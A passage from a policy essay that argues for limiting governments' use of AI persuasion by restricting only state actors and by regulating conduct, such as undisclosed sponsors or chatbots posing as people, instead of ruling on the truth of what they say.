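Lawmakers can reduce these dangers by restricting only governments instead of everyone. Forethought proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests, which leaves the opposition free to persuade people however it likes. Since the 1950s, the US Congress has similarly barred agencies from spending money on publicity or propaganda that it hasn't authorised. The rule is weak, because its main watchdog can declare a violation but can't punish anyone, and the line between informing people and persuading them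 is often unclear. But a government can't easily use the rule to prosecute opponents, because it applies only to government agencies.

Regulating conduct instead of truth also helps. A court can decide whether a chatbot hid who paid for it, pretended to be a real person or was compulsory in schools, without ruling on whether its claims about the economy were correct. Opposition parties could have the right to bring such cases, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on a minister. This would make little difference in Russia, where the government controls the courts. Where courts are still independent, these narrow rules would probably limit an incumbent's persuasion more than a rival's, because only an incumbent can force people to listen.
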